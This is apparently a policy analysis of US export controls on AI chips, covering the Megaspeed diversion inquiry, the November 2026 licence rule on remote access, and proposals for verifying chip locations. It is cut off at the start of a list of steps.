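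The bureau's 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025 would average about 200 for each of the nine officers, or four a week. The real workload is probably lighter, since BIS may have added officers since 2023 and other staff can make visits. But an officer with a schedule close to that can't often spend two days checking 29 servers. Very few of the checks take place before the goods ship. A check at that stage can't catch a later diversion, but it can establish whether the buyer has a data centre while the seller still has the servers.

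Jay Clayton, then the US attorney for the Southern District of New York, praised the FBI and the Commerce Department for "swift action in identifying, charging, and stopping" the scheme in his office's announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The indictment came three months after the warehouse recording, which is fast, but more than a year, and possibly more than two, after Company-1's first purchases. On the day of the charges, Nvidia told AP that the enforcement mechanisms were "rigorous and effective", though they produced an indictment only after the servers had allegedly been diverted.

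BIS could get more from the checks it already makes. If Epoch AI is right that two suspected schemes account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, a few visits a year to the largest buyers would cover most of the known risk, as long as officers bring the seller's delivery records and switch on some of the machines. Commerce could also make large sales conditional on sellers running the same checks, using auditors that neither the sales staff nor the customer can choose.

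Smugglers would adapt by splitting their orders. If 100 companies each bought 100 servers instead of one company buying 10,000, 20 visits would reach only a fifth of the buyers, and each company would look too small to be worth a visit. But 100 front companies need 100 sets of papers, bank accounts and addresses, and enough people who will keep quiet. Stricter checks on large buyers would therefore make smuggling harder and more expensive, even if they also made some of it harder to detect.

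## Megaspeed, a large customer under investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, bought a little over half as much. Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count of the company's equipment and found a gap of about 50,000 processors. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. They have announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

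### How a new company bought so much

According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors. *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Thairath Online's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, describes two changes of owner. 7Road sold the unit to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Huang Le, who also uses the name Alice Huang. In November 2023, her company sold it to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner, a designation that data-centre companies prize.

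At the end of 2023 Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported goods worth about 800 times that amount, and it has not explained where the money came from. Customers' deposits could account for much of it. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The records total about $13.3 billion, but that includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

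Each company that dealt with Megaspeed could find an ordinary reason for its orders. A cloud company needs thousands of chips, and Megaspeed had signed leases for data-centre space, including a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. Megaspeed's bank would have seen a large technology company paying for computing. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia often doesn't deal with the final customer. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought many of its servers from Aivres Systems in California, which has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023.

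The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* drew public attention to Megaspeed in October 2025. That month, a letter from Senator Cotton's office summarised the newspaper's findings. The letter describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, where the few employees said they rarely saw the executives, most of whom were based in China. It also states that Megaspeed's purchases had reached nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales.

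### Imports against inventory

In December 2025 Bloomberg published its comparison of customs records with a figure from Nvidia. The Malaysian and Indonesian records showed imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia's staff had visited 12 data centres in three countries and sent the results to BIS. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be.

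But Nvidia's tabulations fell 50,000 chips short of the trade records, according to Bloomberg's later account in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. That implies Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000.

At the average import price of about $34,000, the missing chips were worth $1.7 billion.

This comparison starts from the number of chips delivered, unlike the warehouse count in the Supermicro case, but it could still be wrong. The customs records run to the end of November 2025, and Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that month. If those arrived after Nvidia's staff had finished counting, they explain about a third of the gap and leave some 32,500 chips unexplained. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records, which would make the total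 too high. The total also leaves out Thailand, where Megaspeed planned to install servers in a Bangkok data centre, which could make it too low.

The mix of models is more suspicious than the total. More than half of the imported chips, over 68,000, were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of these. Even excluding the November shipment, more than 45,000 Blackwells had probably entered the region without an inspector seeing them, and most of those had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report.

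These figures don't fully match. Fewer than 68,000 older chips and a few thousand Blackwells add up to about 73,000 at most, well below 86,000. Nvidia's tabulation may have included chips it had sold but had not seen.

### Where the missing chips could be

A gap between imports and inventory has several possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What supports it | What would settle it |
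|---|---|---|
| Someone sent the chips to China | Official suspicion and press reports | A chip from Megaspeed's purchases found in China, or records of its export |
| The chips were still on their way | The large shipment of November 2025 | Dated import entries and delivery receipts |
| The chips were in storage | Boxed hardware at a Malaysian site, and Nvidia's report of finding the chips in warehouses | A list of the serial numbers in storage, with a sample of machines switched on |
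| The chips were running at a site Nvidia had not counted | Megaspeed's many data-centre agreements | Electricity bills and customers' usage records |

When Bloomberg pressed Nvidia about the missing hardware in December 2025, the company said it had checked additional Megaspeed warehouses and found the hardware there, but it would not say how many chips it had found. The New York Times reported that US officials had also seen some of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia.

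A delay in building data centres could explain why the chips were still in boxes. Megaspeed's internal records include a proposed 100-megawatt Malaysian site that was due to open in two phases during 2026. But a customer rarely wants to leave more than a billion dollars' worth of chips idle for six months, because they lose value. Boxed chips are also the easiest to move, and a warehouse visit in December is weak evidence of where they were in January.

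Other parts of Nvidia's account also need checking. Nvidia told officials that it had visited data centres belonging to eight companies, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. Megaspeed's largest landlord later dropped it as a tenant, and Nvidia would not say whether it had returned to that site.

It should be easier to find out whether the chips were running at a site Nvidia had missed. If each chip needed 2 kilowatts including cooling (an illustrative figure), 50,000 would draw 100 megawatts. That is slightly more than Megaspeed's 96-megawatt lease, and an electricity company would know about a customer of that size.

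There is little direct evidence that the chips went to China. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth a total of $13.4 million, enough to buy about 300 GB300s. Smugglers hide shipments from customs, so the actual flow could be much larger, but no published export record accounts for close to 50,000 chips.

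In November 2026, Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. A Chinese company had used a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan and given the bank the rack's serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte refused to say who had bought it. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site, as Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes. One rack holds 72 chips, so it would explain very little of the gap even if it had belonged to Megaspeed.

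The loan document shows how investigators could resolve the question. Nvidia and the server makers could list the serial numbers of everything they sold to Megaspeed, and inspectors could compare that list with the electronic identifiers of machines they had switched on. If the two lists matched, the gap would disappear. Finding a few hundred of the listed chips in China would prove that those chips were diverted, but not the rest. Epoch AI mentions the gap as evidence of large-scale diversion by cloud companies, but it is weak evidence until someone makes this comparison.

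### Moving chips and renting them out

Some of the allegations against Megaspeed concern chips that went to China. Sending them there without a licence would have violated US law. Other allegations concern chips that stayed in South-East Asia while Chinese companies used them over the internet. Renting chips to a Chinese company in this way was generally lawful until the new US rule of November 2026.

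The contracts with Alibaba don't show that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The internal records don't identify the end users of the computing power, and they "do not show hardware reaching China", according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

Judging by order and import figures, Megaspeed seems to have bought particular machines to rent to Alibaba. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 GB300 modules. At $3.2 million each, a module is probably a full rack of 72 chips, so the order would be for 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The 17,544 GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November were worth $787 million, about the same per chip, so they were probably most of this order.

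An agreement listed among Apex's transactions seems to cover the same racks. It adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by the end of February 2026, or exactly 180 for each of the 249 modules. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) The numbers for an earlier purchase also match. Speedmatrix recorded buying 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips, and a separate Apex agreement covers the same number of computing modules.

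If these matches are more than coincidence, the November shipment was meant for a paying customer and is less likely to have been a smuggler's stock. The matches don't prove that anyone installed the racks, because a front company could sign the same contracts as cover. Alibaba's usage records would be better evidence because they would show how much computing it received.

If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, renting would not have made everything lawful. The November 2023 licence rule for firms with a Chinese headquarters or parent would have covered its purchases, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia says Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. But the business came from 7Road, and most of its executives, including the chief executive, lived in China, according to Cotton's letter. Bloomberg also found a company in China that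 closely resembles Megaspeed. Investigators might find it easier to prove where a company's managers work than to trace 50,000 chips.

The countries on the route had weaker rules than the United States. Singapore does not forbid the transfer of advanced AI chips to foreign companies, according to a BBC report relayed by LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026). Speedmatrix could import chips into Malaysia without a permit. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips only since July 2025, and that its trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix one. Most of the Blackwells had arrived by about June 2025. If someone re-exported them immediately, that may have been legal in Malaysia even though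 it violated US law. The ministry is working with Malaysian customs to find out whether any chips left the country and, if so, whether the exports were legal.

### From the first inquiry to the blacklist

The US government noticed Megaspeed early. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* describes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments that gives the main dates. The table combines these dates with events from press reports.

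| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after noticing suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials visit Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang |
| July 2025 | Speedmatrix records its order for 249 GB300 modules |
| Late summer 2025 | Singapore police question Alice Huang and restrict her from leaving the country |
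| October 2025 | The New York Times reveals the US inquiry, and Singapore police confirm their own |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300s |
| 16 November 2026 | The two US departments confirm a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS announces that it is adding Megaspeed to its Entity List |

Early detection did little to limit Megaspeed's stock of chips. Most of the Blackwells reached South-East Asia while the Commerce inquiry was already open, and the public learned of the inquiry several months later. If the chips did go to China, they went while officials were investigating the buyer.

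Deliveries also continued after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says its ban has remained in place since June 2025, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares that statement with the November imports. A $787 million shipment is unlikely to have been spare parts. It more likely came through a server maker, since Speedmatrix had placed its July order with Aivres. If so, Nvidia either did not tell Aivres to refuse Megaspeed or did not make sure that Aivres complied. Nvidia said in late 2026 that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to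 sell to it.

Nvidia has also described the ban inconsistently. In November 2025 it said it had asked US officials whether it had to stop dealing with Megaspeed, and that they had said no. The question is odd because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier. Around August 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. That publicity began in October 2025, four months after the ban. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026.

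The outcome of the Singapore inquiry is unclear. In October 2025 the police said in a statement quoted by Newsio that they were investigating Megaspeed "for suspected breaches of our domestic laws", but did not say which laws. Megaspeed says the investigation ended in 2026 with no action against it. ProTV's report on the later Malaysian inquiry still describes Megaspeed as under investigation in Singapore.

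The US blacklisted seven companies, including Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not claim that any had occurred. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said it would take legal action, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

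### The dispute over the delay

BIS waited 17 months after the site visit to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Critics suspect that Nvidia's influence slowed the case. The New York Times reported that Commerce stopped its investigation after Teter contacted the agents running it, according to The Next Web's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports*.

Bloomberg gives a more detailed account, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the case. In late summer 2025, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, and asked whether the bureau had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. It had not. In the following weeks, BIS staff learned they had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a restriction that applied to no other company. They also had orders not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix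 in external communications.

Teter separately asked to meet a BIS employee, who declined. Kessler told the staff to keep following standard procedure on the case. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. Bloomberg's sources say BIS had enough evidence to proceed but has made no progress since.

BIS says it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement is at an all-time high. Nvidia says it talks to officials to answer their questions, share information and ask for guidance, and tries to resolve diversion allegations quickly. Megaspeed says the US government has not responded to its attempts to discuss the investigation. In November 2026 the company announced an internal investigation and said it "conducts legitimate and lawful business", according to The National's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation*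 (2026).

The Justice Department's request is a reasonable explanation for part of the delay, since prosecutors may not want another agency to question witnesses or reveal evidence while they build a criminal case. But the reported restrictions on contact with Nvidia came before that request, and BIS went ahead with the blacklisting while the criminal case was still open. BIS also had no need to keep its suspicions secret from Megaspeed, whose staff had known of the inquiry since the June 2025 visit.

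The order of events suggests that Nvidia may have asked for the restrictions, but none of this shows that it did. Bloomberg could not establish whether Teter requested anything specific in his call to Kessler. The best evidence would be Kessler's instructions and his reasons for giving them. Denar's *Нови проблеми Nvidia* reports that two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 November 2026 to ask for documents.

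Some of the criticism comes from inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was sending Nvidia technology to China, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). But the joint statement praised the department for its work on the case.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an extramarital affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Nvidia was inspecting Megaspeed's sites and reporting the results to the government, so an undisclosed relationship between its chief executive and an executive of the customer would be a conflict of interest, even if it had no effect on the inspections. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair when he called Kessler.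 US officials also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. That allegation is unproven, China denies it, and Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. He answered questions from House members in private on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December. He told senators that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them. He also said Nvidia would continue to investigate Megaspeed and cooperate with any government inquiry.

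His denial is narrower than the company's November 2025 claim that all the hardware was where it should be. It concerns what Nvidia believed about its customers, so it could be true even if nobody knows where the 50,000 chips are.

KIOS reports that lawmakers left the private session frustrated and sceptical of Huang's claim that he had been unaware of concerns that Megaspeed might be evading export controls. If he meant the period after June 2025, the claim is hard to reconcile with his company's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. He may have meant an earlier period, or his staff may not have told him. Teter testified the next day, and lawmakers said he contradicted Huang. The sessions were closed, so outsiders can't check the contradiction.

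The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its chip-smuggling investigations, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not regard the company as a target. Huang told senators that Nvidia had begun requiring customers to use software that tracks chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Nvidia's staff wrote down serial numbers during the warehouse checks of December 2025, those records could show how much of the missing hardware the staff found.

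## The United States licence rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have generally needed a US licence, which gives officials a record of the sale before the chips leave. The rule took effect four days before the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, and would have required a licence for most of the company's known imports had it applied earlier. It also covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, so suppliers must ask who will use the chips after delivery.

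The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence". As an interim final rule, it binds companies now, but BIS can still revise it after comments close on 19 January 2027. BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. If so, BIS may not have wanted the new system it has to run.

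### A record before the shipment

Until November 2026, a seller had to decide for itself whether a South-East Asian buyer had a Chinese headquarters or parent, in which case the sale needed a licence. A seller that decided its Malaysian customer had neither did not apply for a licence, and BIS never saw its reasoning. If the server shipped from Taiwan, as many do, there was no American export declaration either.

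That seller must now apply for a licence, so an official learns the buyer, the destination and the quantity while the seller still has the goods. BIS decides each case individually. According to National Law Review (2026), the agency considers the effect on US security, how well the destination country's export controls work and how closely that country cooperates on enforcement. A government that wants quick approvals for its companies therefore has a reason to help BIS inspectors.

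The requirement also covers transfers within each country. A dealer in Kuala Lumpur who resells a server to another Malaysian-owned company now needs a US licence. An inspector who finds the server with an unapproved owner can report a violation without tracing the server to China.

Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each transaction. Each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. It is due by the first business day of the following month, so an exporter that ships a server on 1 December 2026 has until 4 January 2027 to report it.

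| Recipient in Malaysia | What BIS received before 19 November 2026 | What BIS receives now |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned company | No licence application in practice | A licence application before shipment |
| Company with a US headquarters or parent | No licence application in practice | A report the month after shipment |
| Company with a Chinese headquarters or parent | A licence application before shipment | A licence application before shipment |

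The exemption makes sense for large American cloud companies, which BIS can inspect and prosecute at home. But an American shell company like Hao Global could also set up a Malaysian subsidiary and claim the exemption, and BIS would learn of the shipment only after it had left.

### Billing addresses and delivery addresses

Singapore shows why officials need both the buyer's name and the destination. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore because it sorted sales by the customer's billing address. The same report put shipments to Singapore at less than 2 per cent of revenue. Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent.

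By Nvidia's figures, at least 16 of the 18 percentage points billed to Singapore, or more than $20 billion of goods, went elsewhere. Most of these goods had probably gone straight to data centres in other countries, since multinational companies often pay their bills through one office. Anyone who read the billing figure as a count of chips in Singapore would have concluded that a huge number had vanished.

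Delivery figures can mislead in the opposite direction. Under an arrangement like Megaspeed's, they would show servers arriving in Malaysia but not the Singapore company that ordered them. Licence applications and monthly reports record the buyer and the delivery location together, but only for countries where the rule requires these filings.

### Twelve million TPP

A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can use them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began renting them to Chinese customers. The November rule addresses these rentals directly by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a country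 under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations. By Nvidia's specification, an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

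1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Using 16-bit operations gives the same answer, because the chip does half as many of them. The regulations on licence applications, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the individual chips. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. The Vanguard USA relays TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750, which also applies to the H200 because that chip has more memory but calculates at the same speed.

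It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The Alibaba subsidiary's agreement in Megaspeed's records works out to 180 petaflops per rack of 72 GB300s. If those are 16-bit operations, each chip has a TPP of 40,000, and 300 chips, or just over four racks, would reach the limit. All 249 racks together would come to about 60 times the limit.

The rule is less clear about whose use counts towards the limit. Its preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer, whereas Holland & Knight describe access for "companies". If a data centre rents 200 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms, none of them comes near a per-customer limit, but the data centre is far above a limit on their combined use.

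An operator can't avoid the licence requirement by dividing one customer's chips between buildings, because the rule counts the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster define these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia, and the sites work as one system, the total is 1,000 and the supplier needs a licence.

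Renting from unrelated operators is a more promising way around the limit. A Chinese company renting 700 H100s at each of 20 data centres would have 14,000 without exceeding the threshold at any of them. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at every site. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more than the running of finished models. If the company connected the sites itself, they might count as linked, but the individual operators might not know.

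### Finding out who the customer is

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and under US export law knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. To stop suppliers from avoiding knowledge by not asking, BIS expects them to obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers. The checks should cover whether people or companies in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

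Law firms differ on what happens if a data centre refuses. Holland & Knight conclude that the supplier is then presumed to know of a forbidden use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. A cautious supplier would stop the sale in either case.

The checks must extend beyond the direct customer. If a Japanese company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company is the relevant user. The duty also continues after delivery. A data centre that starts with European customers and later rents computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company must get a licence for that change, even though no chip has moved. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that when the original sale needs no licence,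 the supplier must warn the recipient about this requirement.

Suppliers and data centres keep these customer records, and BIS officials see them only if they ask or if someone applies for a licence. The records identify each customer but do not show how much computing it uses, so an investigator also needs usage logs or invoices. Inspecting the building would not show each customer's use, because a rack looks the same whoever is logged in.

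The rule exempts chips that Chinese companies use exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. BIS says these systems do not pose the same security threat. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and the supplier must file information with BIS to use it. The exclusive-use condition will be difficult to enforce because a server can recommend videos by day and train a language model at night, and only detailed records of its workload would show this.

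### The deadline for existing services

Data centres that already rented a "significant volume" of computing to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A pending application is not enough. At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days per application, an operator would have to apply by 17 December 2026. A&O Shearman point out that the rule doesn't define "significant volume" for existing services, though 12 million TPP is the obvious reading.

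If operators comply, their applications will give BIS its first rough census of Chinese companies' large-scale renting abroad. An operator that ignores the deadline may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a data centre that wants to expand, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS has also given operators a reason to keep quiet. It claims in the preamble that a rule in force since 2023 already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. An operator that applies now to continue such a service could therefore be supplying evidence of past violations.

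Companies had good grounds for thinking the practice was lawful. WilmerHale quote earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access, which makes it harder to argue that it already had that power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past services "contestable", and a court may have to decide. If BIS is right, Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba might have needed a licence.

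### Repealing the worldwide rule

The same document repeals the much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. The rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also introduced a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months while companies worked out which parts still applied.

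The repeal removes the country tiers, the control on model weights and a special approval scheme for data centres, but BIS still claims jurisdiction over foreign-made servers that contain controlled chips. Without that claim, a manufacturer in Taiwan could build the chips into a server and argue that American rules no longer applied.

A worldwide requirement would have given officials far more records, but it would also have required licences for many harmless sales. The decision not to enforce it had a drawback too, because Megaspeed's $787 million shipment of November 2025 would probably have needed a licence under the rule.

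### What Singapore and Malaysia can see

The countries where the chips arrive can collect information that BIS can't. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. This would add to the export permits Malaysia has required since July 2025.

The two figures are more useful together. If a data centre reports importing 10,000 chips, and each needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling (the illustrative figure used for Megaspeed), it should draw roughly 20 megawatts when busy. If it draws 3 megawatts for months, most of its chips are probably switched off, in boxes or somewhere else. Officials could use this comparison to decide which sites to visit, though they would still need the visit to find out where the chips are and whether they are in use.

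A data centre that also runs ordinary servers could use their electricity consumption to hide the fact that chips are missing, and officials would need to check the operator's figures against the power company's. Electricity figures also do not show whether the customer is in Penang or Shenzhen, so disclosure helps to detect smuggling but not remote use.

Singapore has relied more on investigating individual companies, including Megaspeed and Supermicro. In February 2025 its government said it was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expected companies to take them into account. Singapore can prosecute a buyer who lies to a server maker about where the goods are going. It has less reason to act against a company that openly sends chips abroad, since its own law does not forbid that.

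### Other countries, hidden owners and delay

Smugglers can buy chips in a country that is not on the list. When Western governments restricted sales to Russia, new routes appeared within about two to four months. The rule lets the commerce secretary add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. But officials would first have to notice the new route, and sellers there do not have to apply for licences.

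The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips and lower standing in the American export control system. Similar pressure helped persuade the United Arab Emirates to adopt export controls after the Khan affair. Such pressure works less well on a government that doesn't know about the trade or lacks the staff to stop it.

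Hidden ownership is harder to address. BIS asks suppliers to look for indirect control as well as registered shareholders, which could matter in a case like Megaspeed's. A front with a convincing local owner and forged leases could still get a licence. But unlike in 2025, BIS can now refuse an application because of unanswered questions, without proving diversion or putting the company on the Entity List. Under the new rule, the inquiry into Megaspeed that opened in 2024 could have held up every later shipment to Malaysia.

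The rule also burdens honest buyers. A Malaysian hospital that wants a few AI servers must wait for a licence, while the local branch of an American company needs none. A 62-day wait would take up about 4 per cent of a server's useful life if it stayed competitive for four years, and a larger backlog at a bureau already short of inspectors would lengthen the wait. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the customer information they now need. The government's concessions are the exemptions for American companies and recommender systems, and 30 days to complete shipments already on their way.

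The rule took effect within days of its release, so buyers had little time to stock up. But lawyers had expected something like it for months, and Malaysian imports could fall in early 2027 simply because some companies bought early. Slow licensing or less smuggling could also cause a fall. To tell these causes apart, officials will have to compare imports with licence applications, refusals and waiting times, and watch whether purchases rise in neighbouring countries. The price of Nvidia's newest servers in Shenzhen may offer an earlier clue, since it should rise if fewer arrive, though it will be hard to interpret if legal sales of the H200 grow at the same time. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would add checks on the chips themselves.

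## Checking where a chip is

A licence application records where a chip is meant to go, and an inspection shows at best where it was on one day. Software could check far more often. A server at a known location can send a chip a message, time the reply and calculate the farthest away the chip could be. Nvidia already offers software that estimates where its chips are, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. But the latest public text of the bill would let the Commerce Department require only periodic inspections. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used replicas to pass such inspections.

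### Registries, trackers and reported positions

A chip registry, like a car registry, would list each chip's serial number and record the new owner and address at every sale. CNAS proposed a similar system in 2025, in which companies would notify BIS whenever they exported or re-exported a controlled AI chip or transferred its ownership. CNAS thought BIS could introduce this under its existing powers. The monthly reports that BIS now requires for some shipments to South-East Asia contain some of the same information, but they list quantities rather than serial numbers.

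With a registry, BIS could have used the serial number of the GB300 rack that Bloomberg found in Shanghai to look up its last declared owner. But owners supply the entries, so Company-1 could have registered every server at a warehouse address and left the entries unchanged after the servers had gone. Investigators can use a registry to work out whom to question once a chip turns up in the wrong place, but not to detect that the chip has moved.

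A shipment tracker is a small battery-powered device that finds its position from satellites and reports it over a mobile network. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought were likely to be diverted. A tracker can lead investigators to a warehouse or middleman they didn't know about, but it follows only one consignment, and someone has to suspect that consignment first. It also reports its own position rather than the chip's. Company-1's servers, for example, allegedly left for China in new, unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind.

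The chip could also report its own position. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning built into the chip as one option. However, satellite signals are weak indoors, and a server's owner can feed the chip false ones. A location inferred from an internet address is even easier to fake, because the owner can route traffic through a computer in another country. Self-reported positions are good enough for an honest company tracking its own equipment, but they are poor evidence against an owner who wants to lie.

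### Timing a reply

A timed check is harder to cheat because no signal can travel faster than light. The party running the check needs a landmark server, meaning one whose location it knows and trusts. The check then has five steps:

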